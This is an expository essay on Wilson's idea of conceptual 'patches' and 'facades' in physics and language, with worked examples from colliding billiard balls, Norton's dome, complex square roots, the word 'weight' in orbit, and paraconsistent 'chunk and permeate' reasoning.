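Hertz's theory answers the manufacturer's question but no longer gives the player the right speeds. In the theory, the balls give back all the energy they store, so the moving ball stops and the other leaves at exactly 1 metre per second. To recover the speeds of 0.025 and 0.975 metres per second, physicists add a term for lost energy and usually adjust its size until the result agrees with the measured ratio of 0.95.

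Treating a rigid ball as the limit of stiffer and stiffer elastic balls does not fully reconcile the two accounts. The final speeds agree when two balls collide, but the force between them grows without bound as the stiffness increases. When three balls in a line collide, the outcome depends on how stiff one contact is compared with the other, and a description that makes everything rigid leaves that out.

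Hertz's method has limits too, because it treats the balls at each instant as if someone were pressing them together slowly. This is reasonable for our collision, since sound crosses a ball in about 0.03 milliseconds and so can cross it a dozen times during the contact. In a much more violent impact, the near side of the ball may crack or flow before the far side has begun to move, and physicists have to follow waves through the material. If the waves are strong enough, they steepen into a *shock front*, a layer so thin that pressure and density effectively jump from one side to the other. The smooth equations fail inside the front, so physicists connect the material on its two sides by requiring that mass, momentum and energy balance across it.

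### The lousy encyclopedia

Difficult cases, including ones about billiard balls, often force a physicist to abandon the standard treatment for a conceptually different one. Wilson (2006), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Formalism*, calls this pattern "the lousy encyclopedia phenomenon". Such an encyclopedia might have an article on billiard balls that explains how to calculate their speeds but refers readers to an article on elastic contact for the force. That article covers gentle collisions and refers them to "Shock waves" for violent ones. "Shock waves" explains what happens on either side of the front and refers them to "Molecules" for what happens inside it.

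Wilson says that chains like this often run in circles and return physicists to methods they had given up, instead of ending in an article that contains the real theory. This chain could easily become a circle, because the simplest theory of gases treats molecules as hard little balls that bounce off one another, so a reader who looks up "Molecules" may be sent back to "Billiard balls".

According to *Taming conceptual wanderings* (De Benedetto, 2021), each patch in a facade has a vocabulary, boundaries, and rules for exchanging information with other patches, besides a domain and techniques. The domain of Hertz's patch is smooth elastic bodies that touch over a small area. Its vocabulary includes "compression" and "stiffness", and its main tool is the 3/2 law. Its boundaries exclude impacts violent enough to leave a dent. One rule of exchange is that the force, summed over the contact time,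 must equal the change in momentum that the rigid-body calculation requires.

A facade is a set of such patches that cover one range of physical facts and are only partly connected. De Benedetto reports that Wilson calls a facade *uneven* when the same word is attached to different physical features in different patches, and that he uses force as his example. The arrangement resembles a building's facade because the patches share words, symbols and a name, which make them look like one structure from the front.

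Some philosophers, known as structuralists, assumed that classical mechanics has a unified structure and tried to describe it. They reconstruct it as a tree, with Newton's second law for particles at the root and every other law as a special case of it. De Benedetto shows that one can keep much of their mathematics without the tree. In his version, connected laws need only be compatible, meaning that some situation could satisfy both. This is a much weaker condition, and he argues that it allows for shifts in how words like "force" are applied.

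### Why physicists put up with it

As with the cannonball, a physicist cannot track everything about a resin ball, whose roughly 10²⁵ atoms would take six numbers each for position and velocity. If she treats the ball as rigid, she needs only twelve numbers, and for a head-on collision only one position and one velocity per ball. A single measured figure, 0.95, replaces everything that happens inside. Wilson calls this strategy *variable reduction* or *physics avoidance*. In a passage Brandom quotes, he explains that it succeeds for rigid bodies because we already know some facts about how a large object behaves and use them to simplify our reasoning about the facts we don't know. People learned that billiard balls keep their shape by observing them, not by deducing it from the atoms, and physicists built that fact into the calculation.

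Different questions allow different simplifications. A physicist predicting the speeds can ignore how the balls flatten. To predict the force, she has to include the flattening but can ignore the waves. If she insisted on one set of variables for every question, she would have to keep them all and couldn't calculate anything. Wilson therefore considers the patches an achievement and calls facades "triumphs of efficient linguistic engineering".

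The trouble is that local success looks like evidence for a single theory behind all the patches. A dispute about determinism is a good illustration. The philosopher John Norton imagined a point mass at rest on top of a smooth dome, whose shape makes the acceleration at a distance r from the top equal to √r in suitable units. Newton's second law then becomes

d²r/dt² = √r

In one solution, the mass stays at r = 0 forever. But it can also stay there until any time t₀ and then slide off, with r = (t − t₀)⁴/144. Differentiating twice gives (t − t₀)²/12, which equals √r. Nothing about the mass or the dome determines when the mass starts to move, or in which direction, and Norton concluded that classical mechanics is not deterministic.

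*Wilson on the Missing Physics* (2009), a blog post about Wilson's reply, reports his main objection, that Norton relies on one fragment of classical mechanics and mistreats what are really "descriptive holes" in it. The dome does look like a case for another fragment of classical mechanics, because its curvature is infinite at the very top, where any real ball and dome would flatten against each other. Norton could fairly answer that he was asking about Newton's law for points on a rigid surface, and that his solution is correct there. Both can be right, because whether classical mechanics is deterministic depends on which fragment one means.

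### What lies behind the facade

Wilson is a realist who thinks that one physical world lies behind all these descriptions and explains why they succeed. He compares classical mechanics to a suit of armour welded together from stiff plates, whose construction seems pointless until one sees that it fits a quantum-mechanical knight inside. Brandom doubts that this realism is compatible with Wilson's own account. Wilson calls each step from one article of the encyclopedia to the next a *lift*, in which a physicist removes an idealisation or replaces an approximation. If the lifts in some of our best-understood physics can lead round in a circle and never reach a final stage, Brandom is not sure why Wilson is so confident of firm footing in quantum mechanics.

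Wilson's partial answer is that we should expect circles among classical descriptions if they all simplify something that is not classical. That would explain the circles from outside classical mechanics, but it supposes that physicists can describe the quantum world without the same kind of patches, and in practice they seldom do. For instance, when they calculate the stiffness of a solid from quantum mechanics, they usually treat the atomic nuclei as classical points at fixed positions and apply the quantum equations only to the electrons.

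A more modest realism would need less than Wilson claims. Anyone with a camera can find out that the struck ball leaves at 0.975 metres per second, and a theory of force that implied 0.6 would be wrong. Physicists can discover that a patch has failed without a complete description of what lies beneath it, because each patch has measurable consequences. Wilson has not asked whether value words are like this. If the residents of the town with the empty lot disagree about which plan is fairest, it is much harder to name a measurement that would show that one of their notions of fairness has failed.

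## How patches are joined, and how a word shifts between properties

Momentum connects the rigid and elastic accounts of colliding billiard balls. The patches of other concepts connect in other ways, and each way causes speakers a different kind of problem.

### Sheets, overlaps and gaps

The three notions of weight, like the sheets of Wilson's atlas, all cover the same things. Brandom points out that such sheets do not meet at their edges. Nobody moves gradually from clear cases of mass, through doubtful ones, to clear cases of gravitational pull. Confusion is therefore fairly easy to clear up, because physicists only have to say which notion they mean. They usually do this by using kilograms for mass and newtons for pull.

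Other patches, like those of hardness, have centres where one technique works best and margins where two techniques both apply. Pitch, a black residue of tar, falls in such a margin for the word "solid". Someone who starts from stone and moves on to brick, glass and then pitch will call it a solid, because a lump shatters under a hammer. Someone who starts from water and moves on to honey, warm tar and then pitch will call it a liquid, because it flows. In 1927 the physicist Thomas Parnell poured heated pitch into a glass funnel in Queensland. He opened the stem three years later, and since then about one drop has fallen each decade.

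Both verdicts rest on sound tests. They differ because of *path dependence*, which means that the verdict on a case depends on the series of earlier cases through which a speaker reaches it. (The order in which people consider cases may matter in the same way when they reflect on their values.)

Physicists can explain how pitch behaves by dividing its viscosity, or resistance to flow, by its stiffness. This gives roughly the time it takes to stop acting like a spring and start acting like a liquid. For pitch, this is about 2 × 10⁸ divided by 10⁹, or a fifth of a second. A hammer blow lasts about a thousandth of a second, while the pitch in the funnel has had decades to flow. This explanation replaces the question of whether pitch is a solid with one about how it behaves over a given time. Brandom mentions a similar case from Wilson, in which physicists have to treat some regions inside solid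 materials as fluid to explain in detail how those materials respond to squeezing and stretching.

Patches can also leave a gap. When air flows smoothly past a wing, most of it moves almost as if it had no viscosity, so physicists describe it with simple equations for frictionless flow. The air touching the wing doesn't move relative to it. Neither description fits the air in between, whose speed rises from zero to that of the free stream. The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl explained in 1904 how to treat this thin region, the *boundary layer*.

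The layer's thickness is easy to estimate. In a time t, the slowing effect of the surface spreads outwards about √(νt), where ν is the viscosity of air divided by its density, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. A wind of 10 metres per second crosses a smooth board 30 centimetres long in 0.03 seconds, so √(νt) is 0.67 millimetres. The air reaches 99 per cent of its full speed at about five times that distance from the surface, so the layer is about 3.4 millimetres thick at the back of the board.

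Physicists can't ignore this layer, even though it is thin. If they use the frictionless equations everywhere, they find that the wind exerts no drag on the board, or on any other object in a smooth and steady flow, but cyclists, for example, feel drag. So physicists add a third patch with its own equations for the layer. Brandom describes the result as more accurate but less convenient, and notes that it still leaves out what happens at the new edges. The layer has no natural outer edge. If engineers put the edge where the air reaches 99.9 per cent of full speed instead of 99, the layer on the board would be 4.0 millimetres thick instead of 3.4.

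### A sheet that overlaps itself

Path dependence can arise even within a single patch. A person who carefully extends one technique from case to case can return to the first case and get a different answer. Wilson's example is the square root.

A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is a number whose square is −1. Mathematicians draw it as a point a units across and b units up. Every complex number except zero has two square roots, each the negative of the other. The roots of 1 are 1 and −1, and the roots of −1 are i and −i. To speak of *the* square root, we have to choose one of the two for each number. The natural method is to choose a root for one number, then move to nearby numbers, each time taking the root closest to the last one.

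Start at z = 1 with the root 1, and move z anticlockwise round the circle of radius 1 centred on zero. When z has turned through an angle θ,

z = cos θ + i sin θ

Squaring a number on this circle doubles its angle, so the root that continues smoothly from 1 is

w = cos(θ/2) + i sin(θ/2)

The table follows z once round the circle.

| Angle of z | z | Root reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | i | 0.71 + 0.71i |
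| 180° | −1 | i |
| 270° | −i | −0.71 + 0.71i |
| 360° | 1 | −1 |

Now z is back at 1, but its root is −1. Every step was correct, as one can check by squaring the entries in the last column. It was also obvious at each step which root was nearer to the previous one, because the two roots are always 2 units apart on this circle. A second trip round zero brings the root back to 1.

So no continuous choice of root exists for the whole plane. Suppose there were one that gave the root 1 at z = 1. As z goes round the circle, a continuous choice can't jump 2 units to the other root, so it has to match the table and give −1 when z returns to 1. But it already gave 1 there, which is a contradiction. (If the choice began with −1, the same argument works with the signs reversed.) A loop that doesn't go round zero causes no such contradiction, so someone who worked only with numbers near 1 would never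 discover the problem.

Wilson compares the nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann's solution to a parking garage with two levels. Each number has a space on both levels, with a different root on each, and the ramp up from the second level leads back to the first. Nobody could build this garage in ordinary space, because the ramp would have to pass through itself. Brandom adds that the natural logarithm needs infinitely many levels. Each trip round zero adds 2πi to the logarithm, so it never returns to its starting value.

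Sailors found the same structure in the days of the week. In July 1522 the survivors of Ferdinand Magellan's expedition, who had sailed west round the world, reached the Cape Verde Islands on a Wednesday by their log, but the people on shore told them it was Thursday. The crew had counted correctly, but anyone who sails west round the Earth sees one fewer sunrise than people who stay at home. A second voyage would put them another day behind.

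Travellers now solve this problem with the date line, and mathematicians solve it similarly for the root. They draw a cut from zero along the negative numbers and do not let the root follow z across it. Every number then has one root, but the root jumps at the cut, from close to i just above −1 to close to −i just below −1. The jump does not have to be there, because a cut along another line from zero would work as well.

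A defender of the classical picture can fairly reply that "is a square root of" is true of w and z exactly when w² = z, which settles every case. The difficulty arises only for "the square root of", which presupposes a single answer. A theorem about complex numbers also doesn't show how common this structure is among everyday words. It does disprove the natural assumption that an extension must be consistent if every step in it is sound.

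Even after mathematicians have made the cut, some reasoning about the root function works in one region and fails in another, though the function is the same throughout. The rule √a × √b = √(ab) holds for all complex numbers to the right of zero, including the positive real numbers. It fails when a and b are both −1, since √−1 × √−1 = i × i = −1, while √(−1 × −1) = √1 = 1. According to De Benedetto, Wilson calls a facade a *Stokes facade* when a predicate picks out the same property in every patch but some inferences that use it don't carry over from one patch to another. The name comes from a phenomenon in optics.

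Inferences can fail to carry over in everyday speech too. Brandom retells Wittgenstein's example of people who speak of having gold in a tooth and then learn to speak of having pain in one. They can sensibly ask where the gold was before it was in the tooth, but the same question about the pain only confuses them.

Atlases and garages are metaphors. In *Conceptual Change*, a survey of how historians and philosophers study scientific concepts, Gouvêa and Brigandt argue that such metaphors influence research and deserve more scrutiny. The atlas metaphor is misleading in at least one way, because mapmakers choose the projection for each sheet and know what it distorts, whereas nobody planned the notions of weight.

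### Birds, aeroplanes and zebras

Mathematicians extend the square root by an explicit rule, but people usually extend ordinary words without one. Wilson thinks this leaves much of a word's possible use "currently formless" (quoted in Milkov), meaning that nobody has yet settled how the word applies in situations that speakers rarely encounter.

Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999), a paper on whether later use can affect earlier meaning, adapts a story from Wilson (1982). On a remote island, all birds fly and nothing else does. Edwin and the other islanders call these creatures "aves". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Both beliefs are true of everything on the island, so nothing in the islanders' use of the word shows whether it means "bird" or "flying thing".

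One day an aeroplane passes overhead. Edwin calls it an ave without hesitation, and when he later sees it land, he concludes that not all aves are alive. But suppose he had first seen it on the ground. He would have said just as readily that it was not an ave, and on seeing it take off he would have concluded that aves are not the only things that can fly. In both cases he thinks he has used the word in the same sense all along and has merely corrected a false belief about aves, and his neighbours agree.

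Jackman attributes the difference to which belief becomes more firmly held. Once Edwin has classed aeroplanes as aves, he will more easily give up the belief that all aves are alive than stop classing aeroplanes as aves. But Jackman also requires that a resolution keep enough of the speakers' firm beliefs, and that no rival resolution keep many more, so Edwin could not have decided that "ave" had meant "fish".

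Edwin's training and surroundings are the same in both histories until he sees the aeroplane. If the extension of his word already definitely included or excluded aeroplanes, then in one history he misapplies the word from then on or changes its meaning without noticing. But we can't tell which history that is from any fact about how the islanders used the word.

Jackman draws a different conclusion from Wilson's. He holds that later use helps determine what a word meant earlier, a view he calls temporal externalism. On this view, "ave" meant "flying thing" all along in one history and "bird" all along in the other. One objection is that the future cannot act on the past. Jackman replies that the dependence is not causal. If someone said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would be re-elected, the 1996 election made the statement true without changing anything in 1995.

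He adds an example from zoology. By his account, naturalists called a zebra from Kenya "Grant's zebra" and one from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river, with no sharp boundary between them. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have called the whole species Grant's zebra. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones do not. So whether an early naturalist's statement "Grant's zebra has striped feet" was true depended partly on where later naturalists explored next.

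Jackman argues in *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use* that if we credit past speakers with more definite meanings than their use up to then could support, we must either accept that later use also helps determine what they meant or deny that use determines meaning. He prefers to count later use.

His view has a problem when a community splits. Suppose the island has two villages, and one sees its first aeroplane in the air while the other sees its first on the ground. The first village goes on to use "ave" for flying things and the second only for birds, but the word they both inherited can't have meant both. Jackman allows that some words have no definite extension, so he could say "ave" was one of them, but then he would agree with Wilson about this case. And even if all the islanders come to use the word the same way, Edwin can't consult their later use when he has to decide what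 to call the thing in the sky.

### Property dragging

Edwin's word had never settled on one property, but speakers can also shift a word away from a property it had settled on. Wilson calls this *property dragging*. One of Brandom's examples is "weight", which shifts when people begin to apply it far from the Earth's surface.

Doctors need to know whether astronauts are losing weight. Since a bathroom scale reads zero in orbit, crew members can hold on to a spring-mounted device that times them as they bob up and down. On a spring of stiffness k, a mass m takes 2π√(m/k) seconds to bob up and down once. If the stiffness is 700 newtons per metre, a 70-kilogram astronaut takes 1.99 seconds. After she has lost 2 kilograms, she takes 1.96. Her doctor will say that she has lost weight and enter the figure next to those from before the flight. But the scale on the ground measured how hard she pressed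 down on it, while the spring device measures her mass. The change of technique has shifted the word "weight" to a different property, and this can happen without anyone noticing.

Wilson calls the pressures that guide how a word is extended to new cases *directivities*. In orbit, they favour different readings of "weight". Going by the familiar instrument, weight is the scale reading, and going by the textbook definition, it is the pull of gravity. The doctor wants to keep inferring lost fat or muscle from lost weight, which she can do only by switching to mass. An engineer deciding whether a shelf on the station needs brackets would do better to use the scale reading.

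Brandom's list of directivities also includes idealisations, analogies, algorithms and even syntax. Reliable methods of measurement tend to be the most effective, but the strength of each pressure varies as people acquire new instruments and interests. Wilson therefore thinks that which pressure ought to win at a given stage is often an open empirical question. He compares our predicates to idlers recruited by the CIA, who hang about in bars and hastily make up a report when the office demands one. In the classical picture, he writes, concepts are more like a careful surveying team that has already covered all the land ahead.

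Wilson defends property dragging on the same grounds as the facades of classical mechanics, rather than treating it as carelessness that a good definition would have prevented. This seems right for "weight", since the doctor would gain little from a new word.

The philosophers Philipp Haueis and Rose Novick have studied a harder case, the biological term "homology". Biologists call parts of two species homologous if both species inherited them from a common ancestor. The wing of a bat, the digging forelimb of a mole and the fin of a dugong are homologous, though they look and work differently. In the late 1960s biologists extended the word to proteins and genes. They had few ways of comparing these molecules except by overall similarity, so "sequence homology" came to mean a degree of similarity. Critics objected at the time that similarity is not common descent and that using one word for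 both would cause confusion.

The usage lasted two decades, and biologists did important work with it. In 1987 eleven scientists attacked it in the journal *Cell*, and most of their colleagues then gave it up. The criticisms were the same as before, but by then biologists could read the sequences themselves and identify corresponding stretches even when they differed. Extending the word had been reasonable while similarity was the best available guide to ancestry, but it became a nuisance once biologists had a better guide.

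### Why it still counts as one concept

If a word can stand for several properties and shift among them, why say it expresses one concept? A shared spelling isn't enough, since "bank" has one spelling but expresses separate concepts. Haueis and Novick answer that a general reasoning strategy can join the patches, and they make four claims about such strategies.

They define a general reasoning strategy as a set of steps that people can carry out by different techniques in different domains. In the strategy for homology, biologists first look for parts of organisms that can stand in relations of ancestor and descendant, then find a way to describe the different states those parts can take. Anatomists and geneticists carry out these same steps with techniques that have little in common. Anatomists compare the position and structure of body parts, while geneticists line up sequences.

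Their second claim is that a strategy connects a concept with its users' goals. Biologists use homology to reconstruct how species are related, so they accept a technique only if it helps with that. The biologist Willi Hennig criticised an early method of comparing species by their blood serum partly because it couldn't distinguish goats from sheep.

Haueis and Novick also claim that the strategy can explain why a word comes to refer to one property rather than another in a new domain. The astronaut's doctor, for example, needs something that changes as a body gains or loses matter, and a way to put a number on it. In orbit, mass meets both needs and the scale reading meets neither, so "weight" comes to refer to mass. This also explains why property dragging often accompanies an extension, because people keep the steps the same and let the property change.

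Finally, they claim that a strategy makes an extension possible without accomplishing it. Someone has to invent a technique, and others may dispute whether it succeeds. In the 1950s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle inserted electrodes vertically into the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, in cats. He found that the cells near an electrode responded to the same kind of touch, and inferred that they formed a column. The strategy for "cortical column" is to find a vertical structure and show that its cells respond in relevantly similar ways. In 1970 two researchers described barrel-shaped structures in the cortex of mice, each apparently matched to a single whisker. Mountcastle accepted that a map of the body's surface was the right sort of response for a column, but David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had studied columns in the visual cortex, did not.

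The two steps could not settle this dispute, because it was about what "relevantly similar" meant. Many neuroscientists sided with Mountcastle because they hoped that columns were the basic building block of the cortex in all mammals. When that hope failed, and comparisons showed that the cortex maps the body's surface in much the same way across species, they moved towards Hubel and Wiesel's view.

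One strategy doesn't have to cover every patch of a concept. Biologists call the vertebrae in a single spine homologous to one another, although none is descended from another. A recent theory holds that the same network of genes makes each one a vertebra, and that animals inherit their vertebrae from their parents by inheriting that network. If so, one strategy connects genes with forelimbs and another connects forelimbs with repeated vertebrae, but none connects all three.

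A more serious worry is that strategies are too permissive to show where a concept ends. Engineers test toughness by breaking a notched bar with a pendulum and recording the energy it absorbs. This measures resistance to mechanical force, which is all the strategy for hardness requires, but engineers don't call the result hardness. Haueis and Novick can accept this, since they hold that a concept need not spread everywhere its strategy allows. But it limits what the strategies explain, because someone who knew the strategy for hardness and everything about materials, but nothing about the history of engineering, could not work out which tests count as hardness tests.

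## Reasoning with patches that contradict each other

The patches of "weight" may form one concept because they share a strategy, but they can still contradict each other. Someone who accepts both the textbook definition of weight and the reading on a bathroom scale has to say that the astronaut in orbit weighs about 610 newtons and that she weighs nothing. In classical logic, every statement follows from this contradiction.

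### How a contradiction spreads

The claim that she weighs nothing implies that either she weighs nothing or the Moon is made of cheese, because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one half is. But by the textbook definition she does weigh something, which rules out the first half, so the Moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other claim, and for its denial.

In an *explosive* logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is explosive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. A theory is *trivial* if it implies every statement, which makes it useless for calculation because it supports every answer equally. For example, if 610 equals 0, dividing by 610 shows that 1 equals 0, and then all numbers are equal.

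People rarely reason like this. *Dialectic Reasoning with Inconsistent Information* (2013) cites Gabbay and Hunter, who argue that people can usually tell where an inconsistency lies, and often leave it unresolved if it doesn't affect what they are doing. Scientists do this too. In the late nineteenth century, geologists estimated the Earth's age from erosion and sediment, while physicists estimated it from how long a molten ball takes to cool. The two methods seemed to conflict, but Brown (2017), in *Paraconsistency, Pluralistic Models and Reasoning in Climate Science*, observes that scientists in such disputes have often carried on in their separate fields.

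Logicians have tried to model this restraint in two ways. One is to adopt a *paraconsistent* logic, which blocks a step in arguments like the one about the Moon, usually the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". But people need that step in everyday reasoning, for example to conclude that their keys are in the car because they are not in the house. Blocking it may also not be enough. Heyninck and Heeffer, in *Handling Inconsistencies in the Early Calculus*, report that in one reconstruction of early calculus with a weakened "not", every statement could still be proved. The other way is to keep ordinary logic and restrict which statements people may combine.

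### Defining a word by its theory

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to explain how a word like "force" gets its meaning, since nobody can observe a force directly. In 1961 he proposed that force is whatever satisfies the theory of force. To write this down, he borrowed a symbol from the mathematician David Hilbert. The expression εx φ(x) stands for some object x that meets the condition φ. If several objects meet it, the expression stands for one of them, without specifying which. If none does, it stands for an arbitrary object. Carnap could then define a theoretical term t as

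t = εx φ(x)

where φ is the whole theory in which the term occurs. He liked this definition because it separated fact from convention. The factual part is the claim that something satisfies the theory, which logicians call its *Ramsey sentence*. The conventional part is the decision to use "force" for whatever does.

De Benedetto and La Rosa (2024), in *Patches, Patchworks, and Epsilon Terms*, show how a patchwork can make this definition fail. Their toy case has three patches and two terms. Two patches agree about one term and disagree about the other, and the third is included only for generality. They have classical mechanics in mind, where "force" means something different in Newton's laws for particles than in the theory of viscous fluids. On Wilson's account, "force" in a fluid refers to momentum that a small region gains or loses as molecules enter and leave it.

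The astronaut provides a version with numbers. Let m be her mass in kilograms and w her weight in newtons. The two patches are

Pull: m = 70 and w = 8.7m

Scale: m = 70 and w = 0

Each patch can be satisfied on its own, the first by a weight of 609 and the second by a weight of 0. No number satisfies both, so the Ramsey sentence for the pooled patches is false, even though each patch is correct in its own domain. The convention is then empty, because it only gives a name to whatever satisfies the pooled patches, and nothing does. And "weight" refers to an arbitrary object, which could be 17 or the Eiffel Tower.

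As De Benedetto and La Rosa point out, this is not itself a contradiction, but the definition no longer has anything to do with weight. They say only that pooling "might" have this effect. If one patch required only that w be above 5 and another that it be below 10, a single value could satisfy both.

We can remove the contradiction by joining the patches with "or" instead of "and", but this preserves only what the patches have in common. We can still infer that her mass is 70, but only that her weight is either 609 or 0.

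De Benedetto and La Rosa's own repair gives each patch its own variables and then states how the variables are related. For the astronaut, the factual claim becomes that there are numbers m₁, w₁, m₂ and w₂ such that

m₁ = 70 and w₁ = 8.7m₁

m₂ = 70 and w₂ = 0

m₁ = m₂ and w₁ ≠ w₂

The numbers 70, 609, 70 and 0 satisfy all these conditions, so the claim is true and keeps what both patches imply. "Weight" then stands for either w₁ or w₂. Without the last line of conditions, the patches would be two unrelated theories. That line lets a doctor who learns the astronaut's mass from one patch use it in the other, but she can't do the same with weight.

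They prove that if the patches agree about every term, their definition reduces to Carnap's. Wilson had argued that patchworks undermine Carnap's separation of fact and convention, and they reply that the separation survives. It does survive for a fixed list of patches whose agreements are known. But Wilson was mainly concerned with the loose way in which words spread from patch to patch, and their repair doesn't cover that.

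The definition also leaves open whether "weight" means 609 or 0 on a given occasion. De Benedetto and La Rosa deliberately don't label the word with its patch, because a label would remove the ambiguity they want to model. Anyone doing a calculation still needs to know which patch she is using.

### Passing on only some results

Sometimes one calculation needs both sides of a contradiction. In the seventeenth century, Newton and Leibniz found the slope of a curve at a point by considering a tiny step dx along it. MOSAIC's *Evanescent h*, part of a calculus textbook, describes the sceptics' objection. If the step is zero, the slope is 0/0, which is not a number. If the step is not zero, the result depends on its size and is not the slope at the point.

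For the curve y = x², the calculation begins by assuming that dx is not zero, which allows us to divide by it:

((x + dx)² − x²) / dx = (2x·dx + dx²) / dx = 2x + dx

We then set dx to zero and get 2x. At x = 3 the slope is 6, which is right. With steps of 0.1 and 0.01, the formula 2x + dx gives 6.1 and 6.01. But we first assumed that dx was not zero and then that it was, and anything follows from those two assumptions together.

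Priest and Brown (2004), in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I*, proposed a way to model this reasoning without changing the logic. They split the inconsistent assumptions into *chunks*, each consistent by itself. For each pair of chunks, they specify which sentences may *permeate*, or pass, from one to the other, and they choose one chunk for reading off the final conclusions. They then derive everything that follows within each chunk by classical logic, pass on the permitted sentences, and repeat both steps.

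In the example, the source chunk contains the assumption that dx is not zero, and the target chunk contains the assumption that it is zero. Only the result that the slope equals 2x + dx passes from source to target, where setting dx to zero makes the slope 2x.

Much else in the source chunk cannot pass into the target. The assumption that dx is not zero obviously can't, and neither can some results that look harmless. For example, dx × (1/dx) = 1 holds in the source chunk, but in the target, where dx is zero, it would become 0 × (1/0) = 1. If 1/0 is any number at all, the left side is 0, so 0 would equal 1.

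A note in Brown and Priest's *Chunk and permeate II* (2015) shows that checking each sentence separately for consistency with the receiving chunk doesn't prevent an explosion. Suppose that "she weighs something" follows in the pull chunk and "she weighs nothing" in the scale chunk, and that neither chunk contains anything about her socks. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "if she weighs something, her socks are green" follows in the scale chunk. This sentence is consistent with the pull chunk, so it may pass, and the pull chunk then implies that her socks are green. "If she weighs something, her socks are not green" may pass for the same reason, so the pull chunk also implies that they are not green.

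### What chunk and permeate can model

*Chunk and permeate II* applies the method mainly to Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus in certain fixed orbits without losing energy. Classical electrodynamics, the theory of electricity and light at the time, implied that such an electron would radiate and the atom would quickly collapse. But physicists needed that theory to interpret their measurements of hydrogen's light. So Brown and Priest put the orbits in one chunk and electrodynamics in the other. The frequencies of the light pass from the first to the second, but the conclusion that the atom collapses doesn't pass back. The method suited Bohr's theory, which was inconsistent but worked. He calculated the constant that governs hydrogen's spectrum as 3.1 × 10¹⁵, about 6 per cent below the measured 3.29 × 10¹⁵.

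Schoolchildren meet a similar problem with fractions. One half equals two quarters, but their numerators are 1 and 2. If equal things have equal numerators, 1 equals 2. Bergstra and Bethke (2014), in *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions*, put the rules for numerators and denominators in a source chunk, where one can add only fractions with the same denominator. The target chunk contains the rule that n/m equals nk/mk. Everything in the source passes to the target except the rules for numerators and denominators. In the target, one half plus one third becomes 3/6 plus 2/6, which is 5/6, but no rule there gives one half a numerator. Results pass only from source to target. Bergstra and Bethke imagine a person switching between the two views, much as people see a line drawing of a cube in two ways, and they think the method describes this switching adequately.

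Brown models information passing between chunks in both directions. Global climate models divide the Earth into cells too large to show a single valley, for example, so climatologists run a finer regional model inside a global one. At regular intervals, they replace the regional model's values along its edges with values that take account of the global model. Suppose the regional model gives 12 degrees at a point on the edge and the adjusted value is 13. These values contradict each other because they are for the same place and time. In Brown's reconstruction, the regional value passes to the global chunk, is adjusted there, and returns under a new label, so the two values never conflict within a chunk. Climatologists don't worry about the contradiction because they know the limits of each model.

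The philosopher Chris Mortensen objects to treating the method as a form of proof. In a note to his paper with Priest and Benham, which extends the method to a function that the physicist Paul Dirac used, he says that believing a conclusion ordinarily depends on believing the premises that led to it. The method's premises contradict each other, so nobody can believe them all. He therefore considers the method a useful way to discover results that mathematicians must later prove from consistent premises. They eventually did this in calculus by replacing the vanishing step with limits.

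Brown replies that the later proofs do not explain how earlier reasoners avoided nonsense, and that people can have good evidence that a method is reliable before anyone has made it consistent. Both points seem right, but Mortensen's objection is weaker for a word like "weight". The step dx is supposed to be the same quantity in both chunks, whereas the statements about the astronaut's weight concern different properties, so anyone who names the properties can believe them all without contradiction.

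### Patches as small theories

De Benedetto's 2021 model describes the patches themselves. He borrows the structuralists' basic unit, the *theory-element*, which represents a small theory by the situations the theory describes. Each component of a patch has a counterpart in a theory-element, as the table shows for Newton's law for particles.

| Part of a patch | Counterpart in the model | Newton's law for particles |
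|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Potential models: situations that the terms can describe | Any assignment of positions, masses and forces to particles |
| Domain | Models: situations that obey the law | Those in which mass times acceleration equals total force |
| Reasoning tools | Constraints across situations | A force on a particle is the same whichever system it is counted in |
| Boundaries | Intended applications | The solar system, pendulums and projectiles |
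| Rules of exchange | Links to other theory-elements | Conditions for measuring time |

The model also defines exactly the compatibility that De Benedetto requires of connected patches. Besides having some situation in common, two connected patches must share a vocabulary and have compatible constraints and links, and every application of one must also be an application of the other.

As a drastic simplification, suppose one patch permits a quantity to be 1 or 2, another permits 2 or 3, and a third permits 3 or 1. Any two patches share a value, but no value belongs to all three. When no common property underlies a predicate's patches, Wilson calls what the predicate seems to stand for a *ghost property*, and his example is hardness. De Benedetto represents a ghost property as in the numerical example, by requiring that no two patches be the same and that no situation belong to all of them.

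Each patch in a chain can also be compatible with its neighbours while the first and last patches are incompatible. If the third patch permitted 3 or 4 instead, it would still share a value with the second but none with the first. So a conclusion might be acceptable at each step from one patch to the next and still contradict the first patch.

The model has two weak points. De Benedetto calls the network of patches a partially ordered set, but he also says that its connections can form loops, which a partial order excludes, so "directed network" would be a better description. He also assumes that different properties must have different mathematical representations. On the ground, a person's mass in kilograms and the pull on her in kilograms-force are the same number, so someone who represented only situations on the ground could not tell the two apart. De Benedetto could answer that the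 model should include orbits, but people often extend a word before anyone has thought of the situations that would separate its properties.

### When nobody can see the boundary

In each of these proposals, someone has to specify which conclusions from one patch may be used in another. De Benedetto and La Rosa do this with equations such as m₁ = m₂, Priest and Brown with a list of permitted sentences, and De Benedetto with links. None of the proposals includes a general way to find the right rules. Brown says that formal criteria don't determine the rules, and that logicians find them by examining which inferences scientists accepted.

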